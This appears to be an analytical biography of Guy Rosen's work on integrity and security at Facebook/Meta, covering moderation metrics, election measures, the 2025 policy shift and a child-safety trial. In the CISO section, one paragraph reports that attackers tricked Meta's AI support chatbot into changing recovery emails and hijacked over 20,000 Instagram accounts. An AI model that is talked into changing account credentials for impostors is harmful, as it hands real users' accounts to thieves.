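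ADL also objected that Facebook's algorithms can expose users who go looking for hate speech to much more of it, which an average does not show. If 1,000 people each view 1,000 items and 500 of the million views are of hate speech, prevalence is 0.05 percent whether half of them see one hateful post each or ten of them see 50. Facebook replied that the metric gave a broad view of overall levels and that nobody should use it to make assumptions about the average user's experience (Abril, 2020, *Facebook’s latest efforts to combat hate speech aren’t enough, ADL says*). Facebook described the metric fairly but largely conceded ADL's point. The group wanted data on users' cumulative exposure, how many posts they had flagged, and how hate speech affected particular communities, including Muslims, Jews and Black people.

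Weak coverage of some languages is also hard to see in a global average. A country with 1 percent of Facebook's views and a prevalence of 0.5 percent, ten times the figure Rosen gave, would add only 0.005 percentage points to the worldwide prevalence. An internal study quoted by Kissane found that Facebook acted on 0.23 percent of hate speech in Afghanistan. By Rosen's count, the company had hate speech software for more than 50 languages and reviewers for more than 70 in late 2021. Its prevalence sample did not cover every language either.

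### The EY audit

Rosen's post cited a coming audit as a reason to trust the numbers. Sarang (2020) had announced the plan in August 2020 in *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*. That November, Rosen told reporters that the audit would be complete "over the course of 2021", according to NDTV. Facebook hired the accounting firm EY in May 2021, and EY signed its opinion on May 6, 2022.

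EY examined whether Meta had effective controls over its enforcement report at the end of 2021 and had calculated that year's fourth-quarter figures according to its own criteria. Sarang explained in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* that EY's accountants inspected records, recalculated figures and questioned staff. EY concluded that the metrics were "fairly stated, in all material respects".

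In Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), EY expressly gave no assurance about Meta's enforcement policies or about how the company identified, labelled and acted on rule-breaking content. That is a serious gap for prevalence, which depends on reviewers' labels. If reviewers were too lenient, Meta could do every calculation correctly and still publish a figure that was too low. EY also warned that other acceptable ways of measuring could give materially different results. It did not examine the 0.05 percent figure that Rosen cited, which was for the second quarter of 2021.

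In its account of its method, which EY did not examine, Meta says that the Community Integrity team, "led by the VP of Integrity", was in charge of preparing the report. Community Integrity was therefore under Rosen by May 2022, and the figures he cited came from his own organization, which made an outside check more valuable. He could fairly say that no other company had volunteered for one, and in late 2020 Twitter and YouTube did not even publish comparable prevalence figures.

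### The 2020 election and January 6

In his second October post, Rosen answered claims that Facebook had helped bring about the attack on the Capitol by lifting its emergency election measures too early. Staff called these "break the glass" measures, temporary product restrictions for times when enforcement systems might not keep up with a surge of activity. One limited the spread of live videos that seemed to be about the election. Another let software delete posts before human review at a lower level of confidence than usual. Facebook could evidently lower the deletion threshold at the centre of the hate speech dispute when it was willing to accept more mistakes.

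Rosen presented the emergency measures as one item in a long list, which also included:

- a safety and security staff of 35,000;
- the removal of 16 deceptive networks that targeted the United States, five each from Russia, Iran and the US itself and one from China;
- bans on more than 890 "militarized social movements", and rules against organizing by militias and by followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory;
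- the removal of more than 265,000 pieces of content for voter interference between March 2020 and Election Day;
- a halt to political advertising from Election Day until the inauguration;
- the end of ranking models that promoted political posts because users were likely to share or comment on them;
- labels on posts about the election, and a voting information centre that showed the results.

The list leaves out the breakup of Civic Integrity a month after the vote.

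Rosen wrote that the company turned some emergency measures off "responsibly and gradually" as warning signs, such as spikes in reported content, returned to earlier levels, and that it kept many others on until Inauguration Day. He did not say which were off on January 6, so readers could not check whether the important ones were still running. Rochefort and Rogoff, drawing on Haugen's disclosures, wrote that Facebook had dropped the measures soon after the election because they hurt virality and growth. Rosen called it "absurd" to blame January 6 on how Facebook handled one item on the list, and said responsibility lay with the people who broke the law and those who incited them.

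Facebook had already reviewed its response to Stop the Steal, the movement built on the false claim that Trump had won. An internal task force on harmful networks posted the review for staff in March 2021, and BuzzFeed News published the text the following month. The first Stop the Steal group appeared on election night. According to BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20*, it gained more than 300,000 members within 24 hours, and over a million more people were waiting to join when Facebook removed it on November 5, but new groups immediately replaced it.

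The review calls Facebook's enforcement "piecemeal". Staff judged each group and page separately and could remove one only when it had broken enough rules. Most individual posts and comments broke none. Nearly 43 percent of Stop the Steal groups contained at least five pieces of violence and incitement content, compared with 0.89 percent of all groups on civic topics. Two thirds of new members came through invitations, and 0.3 percent of inviters sent 30 percent of those invitations. In the largest group, 137 people had each invited at least 500 others, and 88 of those 137 also ran other Stop the Steal groups. Facebook capped invitations at 100 per person per day and temporarily added an hourly limit for some new groups, but the movement kept growing.

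The review mostly supports Rosen on the narrow question of the emergency measures. It does not attribute what happened to their early removal, and it says the measures helped contain the Patriot Party, a later offshoot, by restricting the most active inviters and the groups that people flocked to after a ban.

The review is much harder to reconcile with the rest of his post. Rosen wrote that Facebook had known the result was likely to be contested and had "planned specifically for that scenario". The review describes organized attempts to discredit an election as "new territory", for which Facebook had few policies. Most of the people running the groups were real users, whom Facebook's rules on coordinated harm barely covered. The review also states that the movement helped incite the attack. Rosen rebutted the weakest version of the criticism, since Facebook could have contributed to January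 6 even if no single measure was decisive.

Facebook said the review was not definitive and came from one of many teams. The review acknowledged the benefit of hindsight and said that at the time it was very hard to tell a coordinated campaign from frightened people speaking freely. But if Horwitz is right that Zuckerberg told staff not to study groups attacking the result, Facebook's ignorance was partly deliberate.

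### Polarization, vaccines and Honduras

Rosen had used a list of measures in the same way in May 2020, after the Journal reported that executives had shelved proposals to make Facebook less divisive. He replied that the paper had ignored the company's other work, such as limits on recommendations and funding for outside research on polarization. His reply did not answer the complaint about the product itself. A 2019 internal memo quoted in Kissane's essay cites "compelling evidence" that virality, recommendations and the pursuit of engagement were a significant part of why divisive political speech and misinformation flourished.

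In July 2021 President Biden said that platforms like Facebook were "killing people" by spreading misinformation about Covid-19 vaccines. Rosen responded that 85 percent of the company's US users had been vaccinated or wanted to be, and that Facebook was not the reason the country had missed Biden's target of 70 percent by July 4. The comparison favoured Facebook because Biden's target counted only people who had received a dose. The 85 percent figure also came from a survey of attitudes, which cannot show how misinformation affected the remaining 15 percent. CBS News reported that internal documents showed executives knew of "rampant" comments about vaccine hesitancy.

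Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook fired in 2020, wrote a 7,800-word farewell memo about governments that used fake accounts to influence the public, according to Ortutay's *Facebook whistleblower* (2021). Facebook barred people from running several personal accounts but let them run any number of pages, which could like and comment much as accounts do. Staff of the Honduran president, Juan Orlando Hernández, used thousands of fake pages to make him look popular, according to The Canary. Zhang reported this in 2018, but the Guardian revealed in April 2021 that Facebook had taken almost a year to remove the network. The newspaper's investigation covered 25 countries and found that Facebook prioritised cases that attracted international media attention or affected the United States, according to Global Voices' *How Azerbaijan's government abused Facebook's loopholes* (2021).

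Rosen answered Zhang's memo on Twitter in 2020, saying that she was describing fake likes, which Facebook removed routinely but did not consider one of the most urgent threats. The Guardian reported that in 2019 he had told Zhang that staff should start with the top countries and the problems driving prevalence, then work their way down. That is a sensible way to reduce a global average, but a country of about ten million people would rank near the bottom of such a list even when its president's staff are behind the abuse.

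## Chief information security officer, 2022 to 2026

In June 2022 Mark Zuckerberg made Rosen Meta's first chief information security officer (CISO), adding security to his existing responsibility for integrity. In a memo quoted in Reuters' *Meta names Guy Rosen chief information security officer* (2022), Zuckerberg gave him "overall accountability" for abuse on the platforms and for the security of Meta's products, infrastructure and company information.

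Alex Stamos, who had held the similar title of chief security officer at Facebook, had left nearly four years earlier, according to iTnews Asia's *Meta names Guy Rosen as its CISO*.

### Security and integrity under one executive

A CISO usually protects an organization's own systems and data, and does not normally deal with hate speech or election falsehoods. Most CISOs report to the chief information officer, according to SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations*.

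In a 2023 podcast interview, Snyk's *The Intersection Of Integrity And Security With Guy Rosen*, Rosen described how he combined security and integrity. The security team dealt with software vulnerabilities, incident response and compliance, and the integrity team dealt with abuse by users. Both reported to him but remained separate. He said that parts of them had worked together before his time but had gradually stopped for organizational reasons. Security staff usually face a hostile outsider, whereas integrity staff also deal with ordinary people who break a rule in the heat of the moment or without knowing it.

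The two jobs overlap most in account theft. Integrity staff decide how suspicious a login must look before the software requires more proof of identity. Setting that threshold too low locks out legitimate owners, while setting it too high lets thieves in. Security staff look for gaps, such as a separate login screen that skips the checks. Rosen warned that thieves would exploit any customer support channel, sometimes by telling the same story a real victim would.

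Something very similar happened in June 2026, when hackers tricked Meta's AI support chatbot into changing the recovery email addresses on Instagram accounts, then reset the passwords. They hijacked more than 20,000 accounts before Meta fixed the flaw, according to The Next Web's *Meta hires Assaf Keren from Qualtrics and PayPal* (2026). Rosen was still CISO at the time, but this doesn't establish who had approved the chatbot.

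It is unclear whether another breach happened during Rosen's tenure. Hackers used stolen credentials to take source code and the personal data of 1,500 people, mostly US employees, from Meta's repositories on the code-hosting service GitHub. Kovacs (2026), in *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach*, reported it on October 13, well after Meta had named Rosen's successor, but the report's date does not show when the hackers got in.

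Rosen's responsibility for protecting company information included policing leaks. In early 2025, after staff leaked remarks that Zuckerberg had made at a company meeting, Rosen warned in a memo that Meta would fire leakers. The memo also leaked, and Heath reported on it in *Meta warns that it will fire leakers in leaked memo*. Much of what the public knows about Meta's integrity work comes from leaked documents, so Rosen was now responsible for preventing leaks about work he also oversaw.

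### Merging the moderation of ads and posts

In September 2022, three months after the appointment, Axios reported that Meta was moving Business Integrity, which moderated ads, out of a business product group and merging it with Central Integrity under Rosen. The combined team would have roughly 3,000 people, a small fraction of the 35,000 "safety and security" staff Rosen had cited a year earlier.

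Facebook had built the two units separately when its users and advertisers overlapped little. By 2022 many ordinary users were also creators or ran small businesses on the apps. Meta planned to eventually moderate ads and ordinary posts with the same tools, practices and systems, and to give users and businesses the same customer support. Rosen told staff that consistent policies and platforms would also make it easier to comply with changing regulations.

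Cost was another reason for the merger. Two sources told Axios that it would bring efficiencies while Meta was looking for savings. On Meta's internal message board, employees asked how the change would affect their teams and whether layoffs would follow. Meta was not eliminating any positions, but a source said it would most likely not replace people who chose to leave afterwards, so the merged team could still shrink.

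Rosen kept the division between central teams and surface teams, which he called "satellite" teams in the Snyk interview. New products went through an integrity review to check that they had suitable rules, enforcement and measurement.

Sometimes the company could avoid a moderation problem by changing the product. Facebook's dating service did not let people send photos when contacting each other, so the company did not have to detect pornographic ones. Rosen thought real-time filtering was probably the wrong approach for Meta's virtual worlds, where people talk live. Users could instead draw a boundary around themselves or garble the voices of everyone except their friends.

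He also said he had historically focused on the engineering side, with counterparts in policy and operations. The same arrangement applied at lower levels. Hate speech, for example, had an engineering or product manager, a policy manager and an operations manager who worked together. Rosen built and ran much of the enforcement system but did not write the rules alone.

The merger lasted, although the name changed. In August 2025 Meta advertised for a *Director of Product Management, Content Integrity Trust & Safety* to head content integrity for both posts and ads within a "Trust & Safety organization". The advertisement did not name that organization's leader.

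### The January 2025 changes

On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, a system copied from X in which volunteers add context to misleading posts. Meta also loosened its rules on hateful speech, for instance by allowing users to allege mental illness on the basis of gender or sexual orientation.

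The most important change for Rosen's organization was probably to automated enforcement. Meta's filters had scanned for violations of every kind, but would now concentrate on illegal and severe ones, such as those involving drugs or terrorism. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* (2025) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that for the rest, "we're going to rely on someone reporting an issue before we take action".

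It is unclear whether Rosen took part in the decision. Isaac, Frenkel and Conger report in *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's Sprint to Remake Meta for the Trump Era* that Zuckerberg worked out the changes over six weeks with no more than a dozen close advisers. The announcement blindsided even employees on the policy and integrity teams. A normal consultation is therefore very unlikely, but Zuckerberg could have spoken to Rosen privately. Rosen's engineers presumably had to change the filters, but that doesn't show whether he agreed with the decision.

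Meta's main stated reason was that it had been "making too many content enforcement mistakes", according to a company statement reproduced in Code3's *Content Moderation Policy Overview* (2025). The statement also promised a return to free expression. Joel Kaplan, the chief global affairs officer, said Meta would lift restrictions on topics that were "part of mainstream discourse" (Shalvey, *Facebook, Instagram dump fact-checkers citing election as 'cultural tipping point'*, 2025). Zuckerberg also accused the fact-checkers of political bias.

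The complaint about mistakes was at least partly genuine. A Meta spokesman told Platformer that it came from both left and right, and that the company had been criticized for removing posts in support of Palestine. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, welcomed the admission that automated systems had made many errors but objected to the new rules on hateful conduct. Politics clearly also mattered. People close to Zuckerberg told Isaac and colleagues that the shift suited Donald Trump's return to power and reflected Zuckerberg's own views.

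Rosen had long shared the concern about mistakes. In 2021 he argued against lowering the confidence required to delete a post. In 2023 he said it was "too easy to just take a lot of things down." He described the problem as a trade-off between precision (avoiding wrongful removals) and recall (the share of all rule-breaking posts that the software flags). He also accepted that Meta had to rely heavily on user reports in encrypted chats.

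But for public posts, the new policy reversed much of what he had defended. In 2021 he favored demoting doubtful posts or sending them to human reviewers, and he was proud of the rising proactive detection rate for hate speech. If Meta waits for a complaint, at least one person has to see a post before anyone acts on it, and the proactive rate for that kind of violation falls towards zero. Prevalence, the measure he preferred, may rise unless users report such posts quickly or the ranking system keeps people from seeing them.

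Within two months of the announcement, critics predicted serious harm. Ten current and former employees told Platformer that the changes were likely to increase harmful speech substantially. One former trust and safety employee said the classifiers Meta was switching off had meaningfully reduced the spread of hate movements. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97 percent of key areas, including hate speech and bullying.

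Meta's later figures are a poor test of them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes prevalence as steady in most areas, but it apparently compares the last two quarters of 2025, both of which came after the change. On Instagram, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta attributed the apparent increase to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. If so, a change in labelling raised the figure by about half, and labelling was the part of the process that EY's audit gave no assurance about.

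Meta also reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram in one quarter. It called this "enforcement precision", but precision in Rosen's sense would be a share of the content removed, not of everything posted. With 200 billion posts, Meta could wrongly remove almost 200 million and still report less than 0.1 percent.

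### The New Mexico trial

In March 2026 Rosen testified in a child-safety case in Santa Fe. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, accused Meta of failing to disclose the dangers of child sexual exploitation on its platforms and of breaking two state consumer protection laws. The possible penalties exceeded $2 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Jurors Weigh $2 Billion Fine in New Mexico Kid Safety Trial* (2026). Meta's lawyer, Kevin Huff, replied that the company had repeatedly warned parents and teenagers that harmful content gets past its safeguards. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," he told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026).

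Rosen testified on March 9 about Meta's commitment to safety in product development, according to *Meta's Rosen tells N.M. jury about company’s commitment to child safety* (Hughes, 2026). He said that Meta was always building new safety tools and that he had led a shift towards detecting violations more proactively, according to *Meta Integrity Head Tells NM Jury Proactivity Is Key* (Salvatore, 2026). The January 2025 changes do not contradict this on child exploitation, which is illegal and so stayed within the scope of Meta's filters. But the shift was slow to reach Instagram, whose plans for early 2019 still included no major proactive work on some forms of child exploitation.

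In the last quarter of 2025, Meta sent more than 2.6 million reports of abuse on Facebook, Instagram and Threads to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organization that collects them. Over 660,000 concerned inappropriate interactions with children. These numbers partly support Rosen's account, but they don't show how many cases Meta found without a user's complaint, or how many it missed. Even excellent detection would not answer the charge that the company had misled people about the remaining danger.

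The jury had heard scores of witnesses over six weeks when closing arguments began on March 23, according to *One in three teens ‘experienced problematic use’ of Meta platforms* (Lee, 2026). The trial ended in a verdict. Courtroom View Network's *State of New Mexico v. META Platforms Inc* (2026) lists March 25 as the last day, but its summary does not include the result.

### AI work, departure and succession

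In November 2025, before the trial, Meta put Rosen in charge of AI in its business operations while he stayed on as CISO, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Kumaresan (2025), in *Meta’s Longtime Revenue Chief John Hegeman Departs Amid AI Leadership Reshuffle*. The work concerned Meta staff's own use of AI, and Calcalist credits Rosen with both starting and leading it. In March 2026 Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, took over the programme, "AI for Work", according to Suresh (2026), in *Meta’s CTO To Spearhead Company’s AI-Native Strategy*.

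In June Rosen told employees that he was leaving but would stay for several months to hand over his work. He planned to advise executives and organizations on AI. "This was the most meaningful work of my career," he wrote in the message quoted in Ynet's *Meta’s top Israeli executive Guy Rosen leaves after 13 years*. By early December he had left Meta and was joining the board of Hello Heart, which uses AI to help people manage their heart health, according to mako's *אחרי 13 שנה* (2026).

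Meta named Assaf Keren as the next CISO in July. He had founded and sold two cybersecurity companies, then held senior security posts at PayPal and the software company Qualtrics. He said his priority was to build security and trust into Meta's AI systems and infrastructure. In his announcement, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Assaf Keren Appointed New CISO of Meta*, he mentioned "trust infrastructure" for AI but not harmful posts or fake accounts. His job sounds more like a conventional security role than the one Zuckerberg gave Rosen in 2022, although his responsibilities could be broader than his announcement suggests.

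It is unclear who runs integrity now, or whether it is still grouped with security. Rosen may have given up responsibility for it before he left, since the November 2025 report said only that he would remain CISO. The executives listed in Meta's *Media gallery* include the heads of product, technology and AI, but nobody with integrity or security in their title. In 2025 Meta advertised a content integrity job that would cover much of Rosen's old field, but it was for a director of product management, a more junior position than his.

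Monika Bickert, who had long overseen the writing and enforcement of Facebook's rules, announced in March 2026 that she would leave in August to teach at Harvard Law School. She was planning the transition with Kevin Martin, the head of global policy, according to Reuters' *Meta’s longtime content policy chief Bickert leaving to teach at Harvard* (2026).
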